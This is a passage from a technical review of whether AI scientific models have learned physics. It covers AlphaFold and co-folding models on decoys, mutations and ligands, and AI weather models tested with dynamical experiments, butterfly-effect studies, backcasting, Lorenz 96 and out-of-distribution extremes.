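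The ranking of decoys by this score correlated with their true quality at 0.925 on average, compared with 0.831 for a network built for the purpose and 0.760 for the energy function of Rosetta, an established physics-based program. Given neither a decoy nor an alignment, AlphaFold 2 predicted the same proteins poorly, with an average TM-score of 0.41. It could apparently rank structures accurately even for proteins whose structure it could not find by itself. It also outperformed the other ranking methods on proteins from the 2020 round of the blind prediction contest, so the result does not depend on those 133 proteins.

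When Chakravarty and colleagues applied the same procedure to the two shapes of 76 fold switchers, AlphaFold 2 preferred the more stable one only half the time, no better than chance. This conflicts with the decoy result less than it seems to, because most decoys are damaged versions of a structure, whereas both shapes of a fold switcher are well formed. A score can detect damage without showing which of two intact structures has lower energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov's claim is also limited by what they mean by "energy", which is a function that is at its best near the true structure and roughly follows how likely each shape is. They say explicitly that it is not a literal thermodynamic free energy.

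*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) reports that AlphaFold predicted well which proteins bind to LC8, a protein with many partners, and that its scores correlated with measured binding strength. The study similarly concludes that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, but one that probably resembles the natural function only near its minima. Such a function could help refine a structure but would be less useful for predicting whether a mutation unfolds a protein, because that depends on the energy difference between the folded and unfolded states.

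The evidence on single mutations is mixed. *SARS-CoV-2 receptor-binding domain deep mutational AlphaFold2 structures* (2023) describes a study of 976 mutations in 90 proteins that found no correlation between the change in AlphaFold 2's confidence and the measured effects. Pooling so many proteins may have hidden a real relationship, since the LC8 study found that mixed datasets can look random even when the data for each group follow a trend. *Analysing protein complexes in plant science* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.86 between AlphaFold 3's results and measured changes in how strongly proteins bind to each other, but found the model inconsistent on other examples.

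### New ligands for a familiar protein

The largest test on real complexes was more favorable to the co-folding models. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, used unpublished crystal structures of 551 small molecules bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein and a target for antiviral drugs. The structures of 489 complexes were clear enough to score. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their true position, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a physics-based program that tries ligand positions in a fixed protein structure, placed 40%.

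AlphaFold 3's success did not depend meaningfully on how closely a ligand resembled the most similar one in the training data. It predicted the positions of some ligands to within 1 Å even though they bore little resemblance to any earlier one. Simple lookup, which near-copies make possible in affinity benchmarks, cannot easily explain this. But up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier Mac1 complexes were public before the models' training cutoffs, so the binding site was familiar in every case and only the ligand was new. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the success rates, although Boltz-2 had the latest cutoff of the three models and did worst.

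AlphaFold 3 rarely predicted how a ligand changes the protein's shape. In 20 complexes, a loop in the protein had swung open by about 8 Å with the ligand bound, and AlphaFold 3 missed the opening in all of them. It predicted a backbone twist in four of the 19 complexes that had one, and in eight that did not. It still placed many of these ligands correctly. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models have learned typical patterns of contact between ligands and proteins instead of the underlying physics.

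All of these ligands bind to Mac1, so the test could not show whether the models can identify molecules that do not bind. Kim and colleagues examined this using more than 2,300 molecules that had been selected by docking programs as candidates for three other proteins and then tested in laboratories. Most did not bind well enough to count as hits. AlphaFold 3's confidence separated binders from non-binders with an AUROC of 0.56, 0.60 and 0.46 for the three proteins, where guessing would give 0.5. Docking scores had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79, though they may have had some advantage because docking had selected the molecules. Boltz-2's affinity predictions had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.84.

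### Whether an impossible protein is a fair test

Structure predictors learn from proteins that folded well enough for someone to determine their structure. Lu and Huang point out that such models often train only on positive examples. The confidence score of a complex therefore estimates how good the predicted position is, assuming the molecules bind. A co-folding model also has to put the ligand somewhere. If ATP no longer binds to CDK2, no position is correct, and the old site may be as good a guess as any.

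An unchanged prediction for a mutated protein can be correct. *Rosetta Energy Analysis of AlphaFold2 models* distinguishes mutations that distort a protein's structure from those that mainly make it less stable. Experiments on an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria showed that even drastic mutations can leave the structure largely intact. If a destabilizing mutation prevents a protein from folding, AlphaFold may still output the shape it would have if it folded. Insensitivity to mutations can even help with natural variants. *AlphaFold 3 accurately models natural variants of Helicobacter pylori catalase KatA* (2025) reports successful predictions, but variants of one enzyme usually have nearly the same shape, so a model that ignored most of their differences could also do well.

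These objections limit what the mutation tests show about accuracy in ordinary use, but they do less to weaken the tests as evidence about mechanism. The forces that fold a protein act on every sequence, natural or not, so a model that represented them should respond when someone fills a binding site with phenylalanine. Halving the sun's mass is also unnatural, but it can still show whether a model predicts a planet's orbit using Newton's law. The lack of negative examples does not excuse overlapping atoms either, because the structures in the training data show how closely atoms can pack.

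The models also fail on proteins that exist, such as the human protein BCCIPα, and AlphaFold 3 failed to distinguish some real compounds from binders. CFold predicted two shapes for each of three laboratory-made proteins whose sequences are nearly identical to that of a fold switcher, although none of the three is known to switch.

Someone who wants the shape of an ordinary natural protein can mostly ignore such failures, but protein designers can't, because they search among sequences that evolution never produced and often use a structure predictor to judge the candidates. Lu and Huang show that many designs predicted to bind based on AlphaFold 3's scores do not bind in the laboratory. In a collection of 3,766 tested designs, physics-based measures helped separate the binders from the rest.

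Mutants that someone has made and measured would be a fairer test than imagined ones, and Feldman and colleagues suggest training models on them too. Such data are becoming easier to collect. Lu and Huang describe a new method that measured the binding strength of 18,000 protein variants in three days.

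## Physical experiments on AI weather models

Meteorologists can run experiments in a trained weather model that are impossible in the real atmosphere, such as heating the tropics or removing the water from a hurricane. They know roughly what should happen from theory and decades of simulation, so they can check whether the model responds correctly to situations that never occurred in its training data.

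### Four experiments on Pangu-Weather

Much of this work uses Pangu-Weather, a Huawei model trained on ERA5. It consists of four networks, which predict the weather 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. A forecast normally uses the longest steps that fit. A 32-hour forecast, for example, takes one 24-hour step, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps.

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran four classic experiments on this model. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. The network would normally move away from this state, so they calculated how much it changes the average state in one step and subtracted that change every time:

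$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \big[N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\big] + f.$$

Here $N$ is the network, $\bar{x}$ is the average state and $f$ is an optional constant disturbance, such as extra heat. Without a disturbance the state stays at $\bar{x}$, so any weather that develops must come from the disturbance. Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented it. In the real atmosphere, a signal travels no faster than winds and waves carry it.

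The disturbances spread outwards from their source, much as theory predicts. Warming the model's tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 °C a day produced a pattern in the nearby winds that theorists had derived decades earlier. Over 20 days, a chain of highs and lows extended from there into both hemispheres and was stronger in the winter one. In another experiment, a patch of low pressure high above the ocean east of Japan produced storms at the surface in the expected places. The same disturbance produced much weaker storms under summer conditions.

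The third experiment tested how wind adjusts to pressure. Outside the tropics, large-scale wind blows mostly along lines of equal pressure because the Earth's rotation deflects it, a state called geostrophic balance. Hakim and Masanam created an area of low pressure with no accompanying wind. After one hour, air was flowing into the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it had reached 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and after six it was blowing almost along the pressure lines. At the latitude of the low, the Earth's rotation turns a pendulum's swing by 90 degrees in about nine hours, so the timing was plausible. When they repeated the experiment on the equator, where the deflection vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

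The last experiment placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic in late summer. Those with a pressure deficit below about 5 hectopascals (hPa) did not intensify, while stronger ones rapidly grew into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the water vapour from the initial state, a storm that had previously grown now decayed quickly.

A network could pass the hurricane test by correlation alone, because growing storms in the training data always come with moist air. The wind test is harder to pass that way, because ERA5 contains no large pressure systems without wind for the network to copy. However, Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively and compared most of the results with theory only qualitatively. They also did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model.

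*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) compared NeuralGCM with physics-based climate models. NeuralGCM is a hybrid in which a conventional solver computes the large-scale flow and a neural network computes the rest. In 526 cases from the North Pacific, it reproduced the development and movement of winter storms about as well as the physics-based models did, but it made the storms too large.

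### Winds that are too weak

A model can respond in the right way but with the wrong strength. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) found that winds in ordinary Pangu-Weather forecasts were too weak. The part of the wind that departs from geostrophic balance was weaker still and faded further as the forecasts went on. This part is small, but it makes air converge and rise, which produces clouds and rain. Over the sea, the vertical motion implied by the forecast winds was about 40% weaker than in forecasts from the physics model behind ERA5. These wind comparisons cover only a few days in September 2023.

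Bonavita connects the weak winds to blurring. Pangu-Weather's grid points are about 28 kilometres apart at the equator, but its forecasts had too little energy in features smaller than 500 to 700 kilometres. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa for Typhoon Doksuri. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted 957 hPa, and the actual pressure was 944 hPa.

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, turned checks of this kind into a benchmark and applied it to forecasts for every day of 2020. The table shows some of their results for the tenth day.

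| Measure | ECMWF physics model | NeuralGCM | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength at which wind energy falls below half of ERA5's (km) | 112 | 315 | 505 | 1,127 | 3,128 |
| Drift in the atmosphere's total water, relative to ERA5 (% per day) | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.27 | +0.18 | not available |
| Departure from geostrophic balance, minus ERA5's (m/s) | +0.17 | −0.50 | +1.76 | +2.08 | +28.79 |

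The values of 112 and 315 kilometres are the limits of those models' grids. NeuralGCM did well on most of the measures, which Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute to its physics solver. It also conserved the mass of dry air almost perfectly, but that result means little because the calculation depends mainly on surface pressure, which the researchers took from ERA5 for NeuralGCM.

Pangu-Weather's winds departed slightly more from balance than ERA5's in this benchmark, whereas Bonavita found that they departed less. This could be because Kasteleyn and colleagues included latitudes between 10 and 20 degrees, where winds follow the balance less closely, and squared the departures, so a few large ones can dominate the result.

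A model with a perfect score on this benchmark could still have any of many wrong dynamics. The identifiability radius measures how wide that range is, and researchers have to test particular processes to narrow it. The process they have studied most closely in AI weather models is the growth of small errors.

### The butterfly effect

In a simple chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially at a rate that does not depend on its size. If the error doubles every day, each halving of the initial error makes the forecast last one day longer, and there is no limit to how far the forecast can be extended this way.

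There seems to be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because the atmosphere's small motions are much faster than its large ones. An error in a single thundercloud grows within hours and then spreads to larger weather systems. Suppose an error needs one day to spread from features 500 kilometres across to features 1,000 kilometres across, and half as long for each halving of the size. Even an infinitely small error would then reach 1,000 kilometres within $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 2$ days. Each further improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by less time. Meteorologists who study predictability call this pattern, in which smaller errors grow faster, the "butterfly effect".

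To look for it, researchers run an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose starting states differ by tiny random perturbations. They measure how far the winds drift apart by the difference kinetic energy,

$$\text{DKE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2\right),$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances of the eastward and northward wind across the ensemble. They then repeat the experiment with perturbations ten or a thousand times smaller. In physics-based models, the smallest perturbations grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two.

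Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, did not find the butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather, where tiny perturbations grew slowly. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested several more models and report that none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no accelerated growth. In others, small perturbations grew quickly, but only because of numerical noise. Graphics processors round numbers slightly differently depending on the input, which adds small random errors at every step. The rapid growth shrank or vanished when the models ran on ordinary processors.

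The missing butterfly effect does little harm to everyday forecasts. *AI Meets Its Match*, an article in the magazine Eos, explains that measurements of the current weather still contain errors so large that the effect hardly matters. Perturbations of a realistic size also grow at a similar rate in AI and physics-based models. But the missing effect matters when researchers use an AI model to study how far ahead the weather can be predicted. According to LMU Munich, where Selz and Craig did the first study, the AI model would greatly overestimate that limit.

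### Energy in newer ensemble models

Pangu-Weather produces a single forecast from each starting state. Newer models are designed to produce ensembles, adding random numbers inside the network so that every run differs. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these models (GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Each model made 50 five-day forecasts from 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America.

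The three purely learned models largely avoided blurring. Their winds contained realistic amounts of energy at every scale the researchers examined, whereas NeuralGCM had too little in features smaller than about 600 kilometres. However, energy in the atmosphere should move on balance from small eddies to larger ones, so Chen and colleagues compared the energy at each scale with its value at the start of the forecast. In ECMWF's ensemble, the small scales lost energy and the largest gained it. In GenCast and AIFS-ENS, the smallest scales gained energy, and in FourCastNet 3 they showed no clear change. NeuralGCM was the only AI model that showed the expected loss of energy at small scales.

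Chen and colleagues suspect that the random numbers in GenCast and AIFS-ENS, which are independent from one grid point to the next, add small-scale energy at every step. They interpret NeuralGCM's loss of small-scale energy as a sign that its physics solver improves how scales interact. But the loss could also come from damping, because the solver filters out the finest waves to remain stable. NeuralGCM also has too little small-scale energy, which suggests that damping plays a part. Calculating the energy that flows between scales, for more than one starting date, would be more conclusive.

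The ensembles also had mixed results on error growth. Differences between forecasts grew realistically at scales of thousands of kilometres and gradually shifted towards larger features. At 400 kilometres, most of the ensembles started with differences that were already as large as they could get, so the experiment could not show how quickly smaller ones would have grown. NeuralGCM's ensemble started with small differences at this scale, but they did not grow.

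### Relationships in the stratosphere

Lassen, Thomson and colleagues distinguish dynamical fidelity from accuracy. Their test uses the circulation around the North Pole between about 16 and 20 kilometres up. Waves rising from the lower atmosphere can weaken this circulation, which can affect the weather below for weeks. They found 772 winter dates in ERA5 on which the circulation was close to normal, then looked for earlier conditions, such as strong wave activity in a particular region, that predicted how it would develop over the next ten days. From more than four million combinations, they kept 672 that remained predictive across different winters.

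They ran Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu from the same dates. For each combination of conditions, they compared the average development in the forecasts with that in ERA5. The table shows errors for days six to ten. Circulation errors are in standard deviations of an index of circulation strength.

| Error | FengWu | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, worldwide (°C) | 1.76 | 2.29 | 2.17 |
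| Average circulation, all conditions | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Average circulation, conditions followed by a strong weakening | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

FengWu had the lowest errors in temperature and wind at every forecast range. It also followed ERA5's stratospheric relationships most closely for the first three days, but from day four on Pangu-Weather did better, and by day ten FengWu was the worst of the three. Before a strong weakening of the circulation, FengWu's individual forecasts of it were more accurate than GraphCast's, but their average was further off. This can happen when errors are small but mostly in the same direction, so they do not cancel out.

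The relationships are statistical, and Lassen and colleagues do not present them as mechanisms. Some depend on up to 30 days of earlier weather, which the models do not receive as input. A model may therefore miss a relationship because it lacks the information, even if its dynamics are right. But all three models would lack this information, so its absence does not easily explain why the most accurate one did worst.

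### Forecasting the past

These studies found physical errors in accurate models without explaining why the accuracy and the errors occur together. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common cause, found partly by training networks to predict earlier weather from later weather.

Two networks of the same design were trained on ERA5 at a resolution of one degree. One learned to predict the weather 24 hours later. The other received the same pairs of states in reverse and learned to "backcast" the weather 24 hours earlier. Each network's score was the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal in a standard pressure map of the middle atmosphere. The correlation stayed above 0.6, the conventional threshold for a useful forecast, for 9.1 days in the forecasts and 6.5 days in the backcasts.

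It is surprising that backcasting works, because the atmosphere is dissipative, meaning that friction and mixing constantly erase differences. In a metal bar, for example, a temperature ripple with wavenumber $k$ (the number of waves per unit of length, times $2\pi$) fades in proportion to $e^{-\kappa k^2 t}$, where $\kappa$ measures how well the bar conducts heat. If a program runs the equation backwards, the ripple grows as $e^{+\kappa k^2 t}$, and so does any error in it. Halving the wavelength quadruples the growth rate. If errors in one ripple grow 2.7-fold every hour, errors in a ripple half as long grow 55-fold, and a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place swamps the solution in just over nine hours. Physics-based weather models fail for the same reason when run backwards.

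A trained network estimates which earlier state usually preceded the present one, rather than running the equations backwards. In a simple example, friction pulls a quantity $x$ towards zero at the rate $a$ while random kicks keep it moving. Without the kicks, its value a time $\tau$ ago would have been $x e^{a\tau}$. With the kicks, the best estimate of the earlier value is $x e^{-a\tau}$, because an unusually large value probably results from recent kicks. The best forecast of the later value is also $x e^{-a\tau}$, so the past is exactly as predictable as the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the atmosphere in ERA5 behaves somewhat like this. The data leave out the small, fast motions in which dissipation is strongest, and the effects of those motions on the larger ones look like random kicks.

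Some irreversibility remains, since the past was harder to predict than the future. Worldwide, the forward prediction range was 1.40 times the backward range. The ratio was 1.53 in the tropics, where thunderstorms release heat irreversibly, compared with 1.35 and 1.39 in the middle latitudes of the two hemispheres. The worldwide ratio rose to 1.63 when the networks used six-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps.

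Hassanzadeh and colleagues compare the backcasting result to a video, which plays backwards as easily as forwards, and ask whether AI models learn weather in a similar way. They reject that idea, partly because of tests like those of Hakim and Masanam. Backcasting could not settle the question, because the forecasts and backcasts came from separate networks, and the success of one is little evidence of what the other learned. Successful backcasts mainly show that the data are closer to reversible than the atmosphere is. Neither network showed the butterfly effect.

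### A system with nothing left out

Hassanzadeh and colleagues could not train a network on the complete atmosphere, so they turned to a small system with similar features, known as two-scale Lorenz 96. It has eight slow variables, $X_1$ to $X_8$, arranged in a ring like regions along a circle of latitude. Each is coupled to 32 fast variables, which represent small-scale motions, so there are 256 fast variables in total. With the values the researchers used, the variables change at the rates

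$$\dot{X}_i = 20 - X_i + (X_{i+1} - X_{i-2})\,X_{i-1} - \sum_{j=1}^{32} Y_{i,j},$$

$$\dot{Y}_{i,j} = X_i - 10\,Y_{i,j} + 100\,(Y_{i,j-1} - Y_{i,j+2})\,Y_{i,j+1}.$$

The products move energy around the ring, and the constant 20 drives the system. The terms $-X_i$ and $-10\,Y_{i,j}$ act as friction, which is ten times stronger for the fast variables. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather. The solver takes steps of 0.005 units, or about 36 minutes.

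The researchers trained 12 networks with the same design and loss on ten million such steps. Half learned to forecast and half to backcast. Half received only the slow variables, and the others received all 264. The networks' steps were one, five or ten times as long as the solver's.

The networks that received only slow variables at the longest interval, six hours, resembled AI weather models. They forecast accurately, they could predict the past, and small errors grew at the same rate whatever their size. The networks with all the variables and 36-minute steps behaved like the real equations. Their predictions of the past diverged, and tiny errors grew fast, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate than those of the first networks.

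To explain the difference, Hassanzadeh and colleagues measured how quickly a tiny error in the slow variables grows. The error grows as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. The table lists $1/\lambda$, the time an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold, and each forecasting network's average error in the slow variables after one step.

| System | Time for an error to grow 2.7-fold | Error after one step |
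|---|---|---|
| True equations | 5.5 hours | – |
| Network with all variables, 36-minute steps | 4.5 hours | 0.038 |
| Network with slow variables only, 36-minute steps | 39 hours | 0.0056 |
| Network with slow variables only, six-hour steps | 43 hours | 0.048 |

In the network with all the variables, errors grew at close to the true rate, although it wasn't trained to match that rate. This is good evidence that it had learned the system's dynamics and not just its typical states. Without the fast variables, errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

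The table also complicates the claim that complete data make forecasts worse. With 36-minute steps, the network with all the variables was already seven times less accurate than the slow-variable network after one step, even though its input included everything the other network received. Its task was harder because it had to predict 264 numbers, only eight of which were slow variables, so part of its poor accuracy reflects a worse fit. Including every variable does not itself spoil a forecast, since the true equations include them all and would forecast perfectly from a perfect starting state. But it lets small errors grow quickly, and a trained network always makes small errors.

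### Shorter steps in Pangu-Weather

Pangu-Weather's four networks allow a similar experiment on a real weather model. All four were trained on ERA5 at full resolution and differ mainly in their time step. Earlier studies had used the 1-hour and 3-hour networks only to fill the gaps between longer steps, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own.

With 24-hour steps, the forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, and tiny perturbations grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, they were useful for 2.0 days, but tiny perturbations grew rapidly, almost as in a physics-based model. The differences between forecasts first reached their maximum at small scales and then spread to larger ones, as expected from the butterfly effect. The researchers ruled out numerical noise as the cause by using higher numerical precision and confirming that forecasts from identical starting states stayed identical.

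The researchers do not claim that the 1-hour network has the real butterfly effect. In physics-based models, small errors first grow where it rains, but in this network they often grew elsewhere. At the smallest scales, the forecasts eventually differed by more than is physically possible given the energy in ERA5 at those scales. The network also became unstable near the poles, and the researchers had to exclude those regions when they measured error growth. Some of the rapid growth may therefore come from flaws in the network rather than greater realism.

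### Why leaving out detail could help

Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse-graining explains the accurate forecasts, the missing butterfly effect and the successful backcasts. Small, fast motions have a regular average effect on large-scale weather, for instance when thunderstorms carry heat upwards, but they also amplify tiny errors and pass them on to larger scales. A network trained on coarse data can learn the average effect without representing the motions themselves, so it avoids most of the error growth. It remains chaotic, but its errors grow only at the slower rate of the large scales.

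Physics-based models need hand-written approximations for everything smaller than a grid cell, and these are a major source of error. Finer grids usually improve forecasts by reducing the need for these approximations. But the benefit for large-scale forecasts shrinks as grids become finer, partly because the newly resolved motions make errors grow faster.

The argument may also help explain why AI forecasting works with so little data. According to a 1994 estimate, forecasters would need about $10^{30}$ years of records to predict the weather by finding a past state that closely matches the present one. AI models work with about 40 years. The estimate assumed a simple lookup, whereas a neural network can interpolate between examples and apply what it learned in one region to another. The slower growth of errors in coarse data also makes the task easier than the estimate assumed.

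Meteorologists have long left out physics that does not help them. Many weather models exclude sound waves, for example, because simulating them takes a lot of computation and they hardly affect the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that the small scales are different, because much of what matters for the climate happens there. Leaving them out may be harmless in a ten-day forecast but not in a simulation of several decades.

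### Rival explanations

Training seems to cause much of the blurring, because it rewards a network for averaging over the possible outcomes. In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) added penalties to the loss for wrong amounts of energy at each scale and for wrong differences between neighbouring points. The resulting model kept far more realistic detail with almost the same average error. But averaging does not explain everything that Bonavita found. Compared with the average of ECMWF's ensemble, Pangu-Weather lost fine detail too early, within the first day, and kept too much energy in large storms on day five.

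Training to minimise average error is a poor explanation for the missing butterfly effect. All 12 Lorenz 96 networks minimised the same average error, yet those with complete data still amplified tiny errors. Selz and Craig also found no butterfly effect in GenCast, which does not predict averages. The GenCast test is not conclusive, however, because researchers give every forecast the same random numbers to isolate the effect of the perturbations. Those numbers probably also determine much of the small-scale detail that should differ between forecasts.

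The loss function may well remove the butterfly effect only in combination with long time steps. Over 24 hours, the positions of small eddies are practically unpredictable, so a network trained to minimise its average error learns to average them out. Over one hour, the network can predict more of these eddies and has less to average out.

Another possible cause is the way ERA5 combines a physics model with observations. The observations repeatedly pull the model's state towards the measured weather, so one ERA5 state does not follow from the previous one by the laws of physics alone. To test this, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on 40 simulated years from PlaSim, a simplified climate model that uses no observations. The networks could again predict the past, and they again lacked the butterfly effect, although PlaSim has it. The Lorenz 96 data contain no observations either,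 so the problem can arise without observations in the training data. Because the PlaSim networks used the same horizontal grid as PlaSim, their results also show that long time steps and missing variables can remove the butterfly effect without any loss of horizontal detail.

The number of steps is a more serious rival explanation for the loss of accuracy. Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network reaches day nine in nine steps, while the 1-hour network needs 48 steps to reach day two. Every step adds an error, and each network was trained on single steps from real states, not on its own imperfect output. Pangu-Weather combines four networks to keep the number of steps low. Accuracy would probably have fallen with shorter steps even if the butterfly effect did not exist.

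The Lorenz 96 networks provide a control for error growth. With slow variables only, errors grow at nearly the same rate in the network with 36-minute steps as in the one with six-hour steps, although the first takes ten times as many steps. Adding the fast variables without changing the step length makes errors grow about nine times faster. At least in this system, then, more steps alone do not create anything like the butterfly effect.

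No such control exists for Pangu-Weather, where step length and the number of steps always change together. Researchers could separate the two by training a 1-hour network on long sequences of its own predictions, so that it learns to correct its mistakes. If its forecasts became as accurate as the 24-hour network's while tiny errors still grew rapidly, the number of steps would explain most of the lost accuracy. If its forecasts reached that accuracy only when the rapid growth disappeared, the result would support the trade-off Hassanzadeh and colleagues proposed.

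## Forecasts of weather outside the training record

Forecasts of weather more extreme than anything in the training data can help show what an AI weather model has learned. The laws of physics are the same in a record-breaking storm as in an ordinary one, so a model that had learned them should forecast both, while a model that had only stored typical patterns should fail when the weather goes beyond those patterns. The test is less clear-cut in practice because some processes hardly matter in weak storms but dominate strong ones, and a network cannot learn the strength of an effect from data in which it barely appears.

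The problem occurs even in very simple systems. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a network learned Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when it was trained on all parts of the system's motion, but did very poorly on any part that the researchers left out of training.

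For real weather, the results depend on the type of model. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic and produce a single forecast, while newer models such as GenCast are probabilistic and produce ensembles.

### Hurricanes removed from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled which storms were in the training data of FourCastNet, a deterministic model. From ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment when the pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This eliminated nearly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones (the strongest hurricanes and typhoons), along with a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category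 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

One test case was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. Networks trained on the complete data predicted this strengthening about a day late, but almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5 strength, which corresponds to a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5. The control networks did about as well. The networks trained without strong storms all predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and the pressure in their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa.

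The other storms gave similar results. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the networks trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken towards the intensities they had trained on. Blurring cannot explain the difference, because all the networks had the same design and loss. The usual scores did not reveal this failure, because these networks matched the others on global weather, weak tropical cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

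The training data still included low pressure, because the researchers had left in winter storms from outside the tropics, which often fall below 988 hPa. But those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while a hurricane gets its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Sun and colleagues think the winter storms did not help because their winds and pressure are related differently from those in hurricanes.

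Training on strong storms from another ocean helped the networks forecast Category 5 storms. When the researchers removed strong storms in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the networks still predicted that every Category 5 storm in that ocean would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, their forecasts were about as accurate as those of the networks trained on complete data.

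But a network could predict a hurricane's intensity fairly well and still get its physics wrong. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the wind circling a hurricane approximately satisfies

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV,$$

where $V$ is the wind speed at distance $r$ from the centre, $Z$ is the height of a surface of equal pressure, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is what it takes to keep the air circling. The Category 5 storms in ERA5 obey this balance. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecast storms did not, even when the network had trained on the complete data.

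### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. According to ERA5, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a 100 km by 100 km square around the city. The previous maximum since 1979 was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and the deterministic version of AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data for that place. It could extrapolate from weaker storms there, or learn from similar storms elsewhere that were at least as strong, which they call translocation. The Dubai storm was of the winter type common in the middle latitudes, and the training data contained many such storms elsewhere in the northern hemisphere with at least as much rain.

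The researchers tested whether GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on heavy rainfall from similar storms elsewhere in its training data. In ten years of that data, they limited rainfall in such storms to 30 mm per 12 hours everywhere except around Dubai, then fine-tuned the model on the altered version. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns well and its global scores hardly changed.

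The experiment shows that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depends on what it learned from storms elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence against extrapolation. The altered data paired the winds and moisture of violent storms with moderate rain, which contradicts the physics. Even a network that had learned a general rule linking moisture to rain would have unlearned it from these data. Removing the storms and training from scratch would be a better test, but Sun and colleagues did not try it because of the computing it would require.

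Translocation requires more than memorizing local weather patterns. Sun and colleagues speculate that GraphCast may represent a storm similarly wherever it occurs. The Dubai storm would then lie between familiar examples in the network's internal representation, and the network could forecast it by interpolating. Such a network has learned that storms work alike in different places, as the laws of physics require, but it may still fail on a storm stronger than any in the global record.

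GraphCast also underestimated rain well within its training range. In five storms from 2020 to 2023, more than 90 mm fell in 12 hours. The maximum for such storms in the training data was 126 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. FuXi predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. The 44 mm forecast exceeded the local training maximum, so blurring probably lowered the five-day forecast more than the unfamiliar amount of rain did.

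### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested deterministic models on a much larger set of local records. For each land grid point outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 as the records. In 2020, 162,751 values exceeded the heat record for their place and month, 32,991 fell below the cold record, and 53,345 exceeded the wind record. These came from far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

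Over the whole year, the AI models mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. But for record-breaking weather, HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES's error was nearly constant for cold records, and it underestimated heat and wind records only mildly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the local record.

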